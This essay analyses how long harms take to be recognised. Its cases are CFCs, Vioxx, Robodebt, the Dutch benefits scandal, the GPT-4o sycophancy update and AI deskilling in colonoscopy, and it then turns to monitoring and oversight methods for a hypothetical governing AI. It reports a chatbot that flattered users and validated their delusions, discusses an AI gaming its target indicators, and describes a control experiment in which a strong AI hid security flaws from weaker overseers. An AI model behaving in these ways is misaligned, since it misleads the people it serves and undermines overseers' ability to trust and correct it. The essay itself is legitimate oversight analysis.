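| CFCs and the ozone layer | 1930s | 1974 | 1985 for the damage, 1987–88 for its cause | Treaty in 1987; production ended by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 elsewhere | Ozone back to its 1980 level around 2040 in most of the world, 2066 over Antarctica |
| Vioxx | May 1999 | 2000 | September 2004 | September 2004 | None for people who had already had a heart attack or stroke |
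| Robodebt | July 2015 | Late 2014 inside the government, early 2017 in public | November 2019 | November 2019 | A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2004 or 2012, depending on the account | 2014 at the latest from parents, 2017 from the ombudsman | December 2020 | 2019 | €30,000 or more per family; thousands still waiting in 2024 |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Before release, from testers | 27 April 2025 | 28–29 April 2025 | Earlier version restored |
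| AI in colonoscopy | Late 2021 in the clinics studied | 2019 | None yet | Still in use | Nobody knows whether any is needed |

Evidence may be strong enough to act on well before everyone accepts it, and much of the argument about these cases is over when it became strong enough. Critics of Vioxx's manufacturer would say the evidence against the drug was strong enough in 2000, four years before the company withdrew it.

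### Half a century of CFCs

Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators and later spray cans. These gases neither burn nor poison anyone, so they looked like a clear improvement on the toxic gases they replaced. In 1974, when CFCs had been in use for about four decades, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland calculated that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, break apart in ultraviolet light and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from the radiation that causes skin cancer.

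Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. Ozone varies with the season and the solar cycle, and the expected decline was slow, which is why Weatherhead and colleagues later needed their trend formula. The United States nevertheless banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, based on the chemistry alone.

Ozone depletion became widely accepted after British scientists reported in 1985 that spring ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. No model had predicted such a loss there. An American satellite had also been recording it, but its data-processing software flagged very low values as probable errors.

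The proof came from Antarctica, where ice clouds speed up the destruction of ozone and made the damage enormous while it was still slight elsewhere. Without those clouds, scientists would have had to wait longer, until the faint worldwide decline rose above the noise. There may be no town where civic ability collapses decades early and so warns all the others.

Governments reacted quickly by diplomatic standards. They signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, in September 1987, while researchers were still flying instruments into the ozone hole to establish its cause. It helped that few companies made CFCs and that those companies could develop substitutes.

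Repair is much slower, because CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) reports that, because of the treaty, ozone-depleting chemicals are still declining and the ozone layer is still recovering. It projects a return to 1980 levels in about 2040 for most of the world, 2045 for the Arctic and 2066 for the Antarctic. The last date is 79 years after the treaty. The harm already under way when the action stops, *U* in the overshoot calculation, can therefore take longer to clear than the harm took to find. But ozone recovers once the chlorine has gone, so the half-century delay in detection did not make the loss permanent.

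### Vioxx and the missing comparison

Vioxx was an arthritis painkiller that was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999. More than 80 million patients had taken it when its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it on 30 September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, according to Topol (2004) in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

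Regulators rely partly on doctors to report suspected harm from medicines. This works well for rare, strange reactions. But heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one would seldom suspect the painkiller. In the trial that led to Vioxx's withdrawal, about 1.5 in every 100 patients a year had a heart attack, stroke or similar event on the drug, compared with about 0.8 on a placebo. At those rates, a doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would see about one extra event every three years and couldn't tell which event the drug had caused.

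An earlier trial, which compared Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, had already shown more heart trouble in the Vioxx group in 2000. According to NEJM Clinician, Merck's researchers attributed the difference to naproxen, which they thought might protect the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so they could not tell from its data whether naproxen had protected the heart or Vioxx had harmed it.

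The placebo group came from a trial designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. The trial gave either the drug or a placebo to about 2,600 people with no history of heart disease. Without naproxen in the comparison, only Vioxx could explain the difference, and Merck withdrew the drug before the trial had finished.

Detection therefore took one year if the 2000 result was enough to act on, and more than five if it wasn't. Topol thought the result was one of a series of warning signs that could have prevented the disaster, and blamed both Merck and the FDA. The number of deaths caused by the delay is uncertain. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that David Graham, a drug-safety official at the FDA, told the Senate that the failure to recall Vioxx earlier had led to as many as 55,000 premature deaths. Nobody can check this upper estimate death by death, for the same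 reason that doctors didn't notice the harm.

Vioxx reverses the pattern of the CFCs, because Merck could end the exposure almost at once but nothing could undo the heart attacks. How quickly people can stop an action is a poor guide to how much of its harm they can repair.

### When the victims already know

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a computer system to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It compared the income recipients had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period, so the system spread that total evenly across the fortnights.

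Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and lived on benefits for the second half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, this comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the months without work. The system would record the person as having hidden income while claiming benefits, and a debt notice would follow.

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reported when a royal commission published its findings. According to The New Daily (2023), the scheme actually took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission as concluding that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

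Anyone who had kept their payslips could see the mistake on the day the letter came, without any statistics. Lawyers inside the government had warned in late 2014 that this kind of averaging might be unlawful. By January 2017 the complaints were national news and the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating. The government did not concede in court until November 2019, almost three years later. The prime minister apologised in June 2020, according to an overview by the financial regulator APRA (2024).

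Robodebt raised an average of about A$33 million of debt a month over its whole life, which implies about A$1.1 billion for the 34 months between January 2017 and November 2019. The true figure is probably higher, because the scheme began as a pilot, according to the summary accompanying *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The fault was present from the beginning and the government expanded the scheme anyway, which is a reason to doubt that a cautious start will reveal mistakes.

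The Dutch childcare benefits scandal took longer to recognise. The tax office treated parents as fraudsters for small mistakes on their forms, stopped their benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received. An algorithm helped choose which claims to check, and officials did the rest of the work. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) dates the practice from 2004 to 2019, while NL Times (2020) gives 2012 as the start. Families lost their homes, and social workers took more than 1,600 children away from affected parents. The tax office admitted that it had scrutinised 11,000 people more closely because they had dual nationality.

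Parents were contesting these decisions by 2014 at the latest. The national ombudsman took up the complaints of more than 200 families in 2017, and the wider scandal became public in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), which took its title from the committee's conclusion. The government resigned the following month. For the parents who objected in 2014, official recognition took about six years.

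When the government announced compensation of €30,000, about 9,000 families were eligible, but the full number of victims was far higher and officials were still working it out (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit scandal victims to get €30,000 compensation*, 2020).

### Two kinds of delay

Both benefit scandals had a detection delay close to zero and a reaction delay of years, in the terms used for the towns. The formulas for trends and sudden shifts cover only detection delay, the statistical delay before the evidence exists. The delay in these scandals was institutional, because people had the evidence but could not make anyone with power act on it.

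Recognition took so long for several reasons. Each complaint looked like one person's dispute with an office, which the office could settle or dismiss without asking whether the method was wrong. The victims also had to convince the organisation that had accused them, and the accusation made them less believable, since people expect a fraudster to deny fraud. Robodebt had been put forward as a budget measure, so admitting the mistake meant giving up the money. The usual remedies also failed, and the Dutch inquiry blamed ministers, civil servants, members of parliament and even the courts.

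The offices that ran Robodebt already had the letters, so more data would not have helped, but a different reader might have noticed that thousands of people were describing the same error. A governing AI could read every complaint on the day it arrived and find that pattern, provided it treated complaints as evidence about its own rules. If it took the rule as given and judged each complaint against it, it would quickly reject them all.

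People in the towns receive no letter, so the harm must first be detected in statistics. Institutions may well then take longer to recognise it than they did with Robodebt. Robodebt victims who could prove their case with payslips still waited almost three years, and people whose only evidence is a slightly falling national index would have a harder time.

### Four days of flattery

On Thursday, 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then powering its chatbot ChatGPT, and it completed the release the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they were right. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company knew that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it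 began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days from the start of the release, or four from its completion.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several kinds of test that the update had passed. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over their impressions.

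An A/B test includes a comparison group of the kind the towns would need, but this one failed because it measured whether people enjoyed the answers, and people enjoy flattery. A larger group or a longer test would only have made the company more certain that users liked the update. The towns could repeat this mistake if they kept some councils as a comparison group but measured only residents' satisfaction with their services.

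Each part of the update had also looked beneficial by itself, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Testing reforms one at a time can miss a harm that appears only when they are combined.

The quick recovery is encouraging, but favourable conditions helped a lot. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many could see the flattery in a single conversation. OpenAI alone controlled the model, and it still had the old version.

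A slower harm may have been present all along. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) dates one of the first signs to March 2025, a month before the update, when OpenAI's leaders received a flood of puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with the chatbot. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

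These cases are serious, but they can't show how much harm the chatbot caused. Among 500 million people, some will have a crisis in any week, and a count of cases has no comparison group. The update lasted only days, so it can't explain all of them. The sudden change was easy to detect, but restoring the old version in April didn't show whether months of talking to an agreeable chatbot damages people's judgement, which would be a slow harm like the towns' loss.

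Withdrawing GPT-4o proved much harder than withdrawing one update to it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users said they needed more time and preferred it. OpenAI finally retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). By then users had become attached to it, which is a mild form of entrenchment.

### Did AI make doctors worse at finding growths?

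The colonoscopy study is the closest of the six to the town example, because it concerns people who may lose a skill when AI does part of their work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

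Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen, and it was switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

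Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Allowing for the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

The study included no clinics that went without AI throughout, so any other change that winter could explain the result. One such change was the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, within weeks of the AI's arrival. The clinics filled the free places with patients from their waiting lists, and examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggested that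 the heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

One of the study's own figures fits this criticism. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below their rate before the AI was introduced, though the difference may be due to chance. If workload or a different mix of patients had lowered detection for everyone, the rate would have fallen both with and without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors became worse and the AI made up only part of the loss. If so, some earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because they compared it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

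Another possibility is that the doctors moved their attention elsewhere. In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort on spotting them and more on examining the whole bowel or judging what they find. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their published reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not definitive conclusions.

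Two other studies found no decline. One, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed a single centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring, but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss.

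In the Norwegian follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm was 29.7% before AI and 30.0% after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, it went from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

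This is good evidence against a large and lasting loss, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still includes a fall to roughly 23%. The studies also tested slightly different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided rate fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI has gone. Mori co-authored both the Polish study and the Norwegian one, which is the best evidence against the most alarming reading of the Polish result.

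In *Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026), Sánchez reviewed the research and classed the evidence for lost skill as a signal from a single study open to confounding. That seems right. The Polish result is too weak to establish that AI made the doctors worse, but it should prompt more tests.

The dispute also shows how long a fairly easy question can stay open. Colonoscopy has a good measure of skill, thousands of recorded examinations and doctors who work both with and without AI. Even so, the Polish study's results appeared in August 2025, almost three and a half years after its last examination in March 2022. A smaller effect would take much longer to detect, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. Detecting a fall of one percentage point instead of six would take about 36 times as many patients, or some 52,000.

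### What the known cases leave out

A list of recognised harms leaves out those nobody has found yet, so it makes the usual delay look too short. Suppose a hundred harms began 30 years ago, and researchers have the same small chance each year of finding each hidden harm, so that the average delay is 40 years. By now they will have found about 53 of the hundred, after an average of 13 years. Anyone who studied only those 53 would conclude that harms typically take 13 years to find, about a third of the true average.

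The distortion is greatest for recent technology. The clinics in Poland adopted their AI in 2021, so no study of them could yet show a skill loss that takes 23 years to detect. In 2026, people would see only AI harms that came to light within a few years, whether or not slower harms existed.

The selection is also biased in the other direction, towards long delays. Cases become famous because the delay was outrageous, and nobody writes the history of a faulty benefit rule that a clerk noticed and corrected in a week. Six well-known cases therefore can't be used to estimate an average delay. They do show that harms can go unrecognised for years even when evidence is plentiful, and for decades when it isn't.

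### How often is the alarm false?

If overseers respond to long delays by acting on weaker evidence, they will sometimes stop a harmless change. In the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that had been called false alarms about health or the environment, and judged that only four really were. These were the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976 and the alarms over saccharin, irradiated food and southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize. In many of the others, the risk had turned out to be real, scientists still disagreed about it, or governments had never regulated it.

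The finding helps correct the idea that regulators are constantly banning harmless things. But four out of 88 is the share of false-alarm complaints that were justified, not the false-alarm rate. To measure that rate, researchers would need a complete list of alarms, including the many that experts investigated and quietly dropped.

The review's method of sorting cases also favours a low count of false alarms. It doesn't count an unresolved alarm as false, and many alarms about harmless things will stay unresolved, because showing that a harm is absent is as hard as detecting a very small one. The colonoscopy warning would count as unresolved today, even if it eventually proves mistaken. Most of the alarms in the review had also attracted scientific or public attention before anyone called them false. A system that watched 1,200 social indicators for a governing AI would produce many more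 doubtful alarms.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. Robodebt and the Dutch fraud checks were themselves monitoring systems, built to detect overpayment and fraud. They reported wrongdoing that had not happened, and governments treated the reports as proof. If officials had responded to each report only by phoning the person and asking for payslips, the same error rate would have done far less damage.

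The Dutch government then made the opposite mistake while repairing the first. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), citing an investigation by the newspaper NRC, reports that the government compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, despite warnings from officials. At €30,000 or more each, the payments total at least €600 million.

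## Could better monitoring or prediction remove the delay?

Better monitoring and prediction could remove much of the delay in detecting harms that somebody already suspects, but they would help much less with harms that nobody has thought of. People recognised past harms late partly because they measured the wrong things or ignored the evidence they had. A very capable AI that measured far more, and could predict where its reforms would lead, might not have to wait for the damage to show when it already knew what to look for.

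### Measuring more

The lower bound on detection delay applies to a fixed set of data, but a capable AI could collect more. Suppose a harm shifts 25 indicators at once, each by a tenth of its normal noise. With one false alarm allowed per century, detecting the harm from one indicator would take 22 years. If the noise is independent across all 25, together they are as good as one indicator that shifts by half its noise, and the alarm comes after 32 months.

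Indicators of town life are rarely independent, though, because a recession or a hard winter moves many of them together. If the noise in any two has a correlation of 0.3, the 25 contain only as much information as three independent ones, and the wait is almost twelve years. The watcher also has to know which 25 to combine. Halme and Koivunen (2026) note in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that adding data streams makes it harder to estimate what has changed in each, which makes the change harder to detect.

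### Keeping some towns unchanged

A comparison group deals with the shared noise. Suppose the governing AI takes over 100 towns, picked at random, while another 100 keep their councils. Subtracting one group's average from the other's leaves only each town's own noise. Let this be 10% a month, as large as the noise in the national index, and independent from town to town. The average of 100 towns then has noise of 10%/√100, or 1%, and the difference between the two averages has noise of

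√(1² + 1²) = 1.41%

This is 0.141 times the noise in the national index. By the trend formula, the wait is proportional to the noise raised to the power of 2/3, so it falls from 23.4 years to

23.4 × 0.141^(2/3) ≈ 6.4 years

By then, each of the 100 towns under the AI has lost 3.2% of its civic ability, or about three towns' worth in total. If the AI had taken over all 10,000 towns at once, the loss by the time of detection would have been about 1,170 towns' worth.

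Adding towns shortens the wait only slowly. With 1,000 in each group the wait is three years, and halving it always takes eight times as many towns. The groups will also differ in ways that don't average out. If 1% noise remains in the difference between them however many towns take part, the wait never falls below about five years. A long record from before the handover may be more useful. If analysts know from it exactly how the groups differed at the handover, they need to estimate only how fast the groups are moving apart, which halves the standard error and cuts the wait from 6.4 years to about four.

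Some harms would still take a long time to detect. A decline of 1% per decade would take almost 19 years to detect with 100 towns in each group. A harm with a latency of ten years would take 16.4 years, because there would be no effect to find during the first ten.

Voters in the unchanged towns may object to waiting for faster permits. Staggered introduction is a compromise in which every town eventually gets the AI, and the towns still waiting serve as the comparison group. The order is random because, if the most eager towns went first, their eagerness could explain any later difference. The schedule also limits what the comparison can show. If the last town changes after three years, the first towns are 1.5% behind by then, and the gap stops growing. A harm that begins ten years after each handover would appear in the first towns only three years before it reached the last.

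### What well-measured companies do

Online platforms come closer than any government to measuring everything. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed about judging long-run effects. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts three days to three months, so companies have to extrapolate from short-run results to estimate long-run effects.

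Predicting long-term effects from short-term data usually works. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of experiments. It concludes that the chance to run more tests outweighs the greater reliability of long ones. That is sensible for a company that can withdraw a bad feature the following week. But two months is a short horizon, and a country can't run 200 trials of handing its town councils over to an AI.

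Some effects reverse over time. Facebook switched off several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months. The experts consider such reversals rare, but they acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce because long experiments are expensive and companies run few of them. They conclude that there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

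### Early indicators and how they mislead

When an outcome takes too long to arrive, analysts can measure something earlier that predicts it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surrogate Index*, using a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. They set aside the later results from one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how people's early employment, earnings and benefits predicted their later employment. Six quarters of data from Riverside were then enough to come close to the programme's nine-year effect, cutting the wait by five sixths.

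The method assumes that the programme's whole effect passes through the early indicators. It also assumes that the link between early and late outcomes is the same in the setting where analysts estimated it and the setting where they apply it. Nobody can test the first assumption until the late outcomes of the people in the programme are known, and the method was meant to avoid that wait.

Hidden common causes can also make early indicators misleading. Energetic residents might give a town both crowded meetings and high civic ability, so crowding the meetings elsewhere would do less good than we would predict from the records. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how such causes can produce the "surrogate paradox", in which the early indicator improves while the real outcome gets worse.

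Patients have died because of this paradox. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave 1,498 patients either a placebo or a drug that suppresses extra heartbeats after a heart attack, which doctors hoped would prevent deaths. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but the trial ended early, after an average of ten months, because patients taking them were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a drug for severe sepsis that resolved shock within 72 hours more often but raised the death rate.

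Blood pressure works as a stand-in for heart attacks and strokes in drug trials. By the time Ellenberg (1993) wrote *Surrogate endpoints*, trials had amply shown that lowering blood pressure reduces both, so a new drug only had to be shown to lower it. But those earlier trials had to wait for the heart attacks and strokes to happen. A stand-in saves time only after someone has waited for the real outcome once. No country has lived under a governing AI for twenty years, so no stand-in for harms that take that long to appear has been tested this way.

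The most promising early indicator in the towns is practice, which drops by a fifth immediately after the handover. If a monthly count of residents who chair a meeting or work on a budget has noise of 10% and a correlation of 0.5 between months, CUSUM would detect the drop in about nine months. But everybody already knows that residents practise less, because the AI has taken over the work. People disagree about whether this will do any harm, and they can't settle that with the count.

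An AI can also make an indicator less reliable by targeting it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform that finds that users who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and starts sending everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it may no longer predict activity on day 60. Similarly, a governing AI with a target for civic practice could invite residents to chair meetings at which nobody decides anything. It could do this without deceiving anyone. Overseers could reduce the problem by keeping some indicators out of the AI's targets and having independent people collect them, although the AI would still be shaping the towns those people visit.

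### Acting on a prediction

Prediction takes a different route, by estimating the present from old data. The classic method is the Smith predictor, which the engineer Otto J. M. Smith proposed in 1957 and Mirkin (2024) explains in *Time Delays in Control Systems*. The controller runs a model alongside the real system. It takes the latest measurement, which is *T* years old, and adds the change that the model shows since then:

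estimate = *x*(*t* − *T*) + [*m*(*t*) − *m*(*t* − *T*)]

Here *x* is the real shortfall in civic ability and *m* is the shortfall in the model. If the model is right, *m* has changed as much as *x* since the survey, so the estimate equals *x*(*t*), the shortfall today. The delayed equation then becomes *x*′(*t*) = −*k* *x*(*t*), which never overshoots. With a gain of 0.1 a year and ten-year-old surveys, a shortfall of 100 shrinks to 37 after ten years and 14 after twenty, instead of falling to −50. The beer-game rule of subtracting everything already on order works the same way.

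The predictor copes well with some mistakes in the model. Suppose council training is really 1 + *e* times as effective as the model assumes. Then the loop follows

*m*′(*t*) = −*k* *m*(*t*) − *ke* *m*(*t* − *T*)

The first term uses up-to-date information, and the second uses old information. If *e* is between −1 and 1, the first term dominates and the swings die out, however long the delay. The training can therefore be almost twice as effective as assumed without making the loop unstable. If it is three times as effective, the swings grow once *kT* exceeds about 1.2, compared with 0.52 without a predictor. *Computer Aided Control System Design for Time Delay Systems using MATLAB* (2020) found that a Smith predictor with a somewhat wrong model performed only slightly worse and still beat an ordinary controller.

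A mistake about the length of the delay is more dangerous for a fast controller. The controller then compares the survey with the model's value for the wrong year, so part of its own earlier correction looks like a new error. It corrects that too, which creates a new feedback loop. Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, derives a condition that rules out growing swings. For the loop in the towns, it becomes

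gain × error in the assumed delay < 1

With prediction, the limit on the gain therefore depends on the uncertainty about the delay rather than its length. If the surveys are ten years old, give or take one year, any gain below 1 per year is safe, compared with 0.157 per year without a predictor. If the estimate of the delay could be off by ten years, the condition guarantees stability only for gains below 0.1 per year.

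Mirkin calculates the exact limits for the same loop. With an assumed delay of ten years and a gain just below 0.3 a year, the loop stays stable unless the real delay exceeds 24 years. With a gain just above 0.3, it is stable only if the real delay is between about 4.4 and 17 years. As the gain rises further, the tolerable error in the assumed delay shrinks towards zero. An AI that relied on its predictor to act as fast as it could would therefore need to know the delay almost perfectly.

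All this covers only the effects that the model includes. If something outside the model adds *d* to the shortfall each year, the estimated shortfall is too low by *dT*, where *T* is the number of years since the latest survey. At half a point a year, an AI with ten-year-old surveys would overestimate civic ability by five points. In Wafi's equations, too, the predictor removes the delay from the feedback loop, but the controller still responds late to unexpected disturbances, which would include a slow harm that nobody foresaw.

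### Could an AI foresee the harm?

A more capable AI would presumably have a better model, and AI forecasting has improved quickly. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

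The towns need a less traditional kind of forecast, one that estimates how much lower civic ability would be in 2050 if the AI took over the councils than if it did not. Alexander lists conditional forecasts like this first among the remaining challenges. Unless some towns keep their councils, only one of the two futures happens, which makes the forecasts hard to score. They also take decades to resolve, so forecasters get few chances to learn from their mistakes.

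*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that, across 28 models, the more capable ones made better short-term forecasts but worse long-term ones. They extended existing trends further upwards, and their forecasts were far off when the trends broke. Newer models may have overcome this, but the same mistake would be easy to make about a town whose services improve every year while its people forget how to run them.

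Even with perfect forecasts, an AI could fail the towns for the same reason it could with perfect measurements. If it values civic ability only as a means to good services, it might correctly predict a 12% loss of that ability by 2050 but list it as a neutral consequence, because its values don't count the loss itself as harm.

People could partly avoid this problem by asking the AI for factual predictions, such as how many residents will be able to read a budget in 2050, and judging for themselves which ones matter. They would then have to stop a popular reform because of a forecast, before anyone had been hurt.

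### Learning from losses that come to light late

Perhaps the AI doesn't need to foresee anything, if it can learn from its mistakes whenever they come to light. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove a guarantee of this kind. In their method, a strong AI proposes several actions and weaker AI overseers score them. An action gets a penalty if its scores differ from those of a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. After each step, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weight of the penalty, *λ*:

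next *λ* = *λ* + *η*(loss − *α*)

Here *α* is the average loss people are prepared to accept, and *η* sets how fast the weight changes. The AI becomes more cautious when the loss is above *α* and less cautious when it is below.

The method works when losses are visible at once. In a test on 300 software problems, Overman and Bayati told the strong AI to hide a security flaw in about half of its most thorough solutions. The system accepted a flawed solution for 55% of the problems without oversight and for 5.0% with *α* set to 5%. But the share of problems solved also fell, from 29.0% to 14.3%, not far above the 12.0% that the fallback achieved alone.

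If news of a loss can arrive up to *D* steps late, the guarantee survives. The average loss after step *t* is still at most *α* plus a term that shrinks over time, and the delay adds only

*D*/(*t* + 1)

to that term. This approaches zero eventually, but in the towns it takes a very long time. With one decision a month and a detection delay of 23.4 years, *D* is about 281. For the first 23.4 years, the added term is at least 1, which makes the guarantee empty because no loss can exceed 1 anyway. The term falls below 0.05 only after twenty times the delay, or about 468 years. More frequent decisions would not help, since they increase *D* and *t* in the same proportion. Cutting the detection delay to 6.4 years with a comparison group would still leave a wait of 128 years. These are worst-case figures and the actual losses might be much smaller, but the proof does not promise that.

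A limit on average loss also doesn't protect against an irreversible loss. Suppose the AI sells every town hall in its first month. If its designers count this as a loss of 1 in that month and 0 afterwards, the average monthly loss over ten years is 1/120, well within a 5% target, even though the halls are still gone. If they instead count a loss for every month without the halls, no available action has zero loss after the sale. The proof assumes that the fallback always has zero loss, so it no longer applies. Overman and Bayati write that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

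### How much of the delay remains?

For the decline of 0.5% a year in the towns, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Time until the evidence or estimate is available | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| National index alone | 23.4 years | Consistent measurement throughout |
| 100 changed and 100 unchanged towns | 6.4 years | Independent noise, and 100 towns that keep their councils |
| The same, with a long earlier record | About 4 years | Knowing exactly how the groups differed before |
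| Counting practice instead of ability | About 9 months | Proof from elsewhere that lost practice leads to lost ability |
| Prediction | No wait in principle | A model that already includes the harm, and values that count it as one |

The comparison group is the most dependable of these because it can reveal a harm without a theory of how the harm works. It could also make repair possible. With a reversal window of 15 years and two years for parliament to act, detection after 6.4 years leaves more than six years for rebuilding, and councillors in the unchanged towns can still teach those in the other towns.

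Keeping some towns unchanged for comparison means forgoing, for years, improvements the AI could make there. Prediction can help choose what to measure in those towns. But if neither the AI nor its overseers have thought of a harm, there may be no unchanged towns left to compare by the time somebody suspects it.

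## How fast should change go while its harms are unknown?

A country that compares 100 towns under a governing AI with 100 that keep their councils must decide whether to hand over its other 9,800 towns now or wait for the results. Waiting deprives those towns of better services for years, but handing them over may do harm that nobody can undo. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, and their advice depends on how people would learn of the harm and whether they could still reverse the change.

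### What an open choice is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, working separately, studied when a government should develop wild land that it could never restore. They found that if the government will later learn more about the land's value, it should be more reluctant to develop now than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests. Economists call the difference quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step.

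Suppose a town that has handed its decisions to the AI can sell its empty hall for 10. There is a 30% chance that residents will want their council back, which would make the hall worth 30 to them. Otherwise it is worth nothing. Keeping the hall permanently is therefore worth 9 on average, so the town should sell if it has to make a final decision now.

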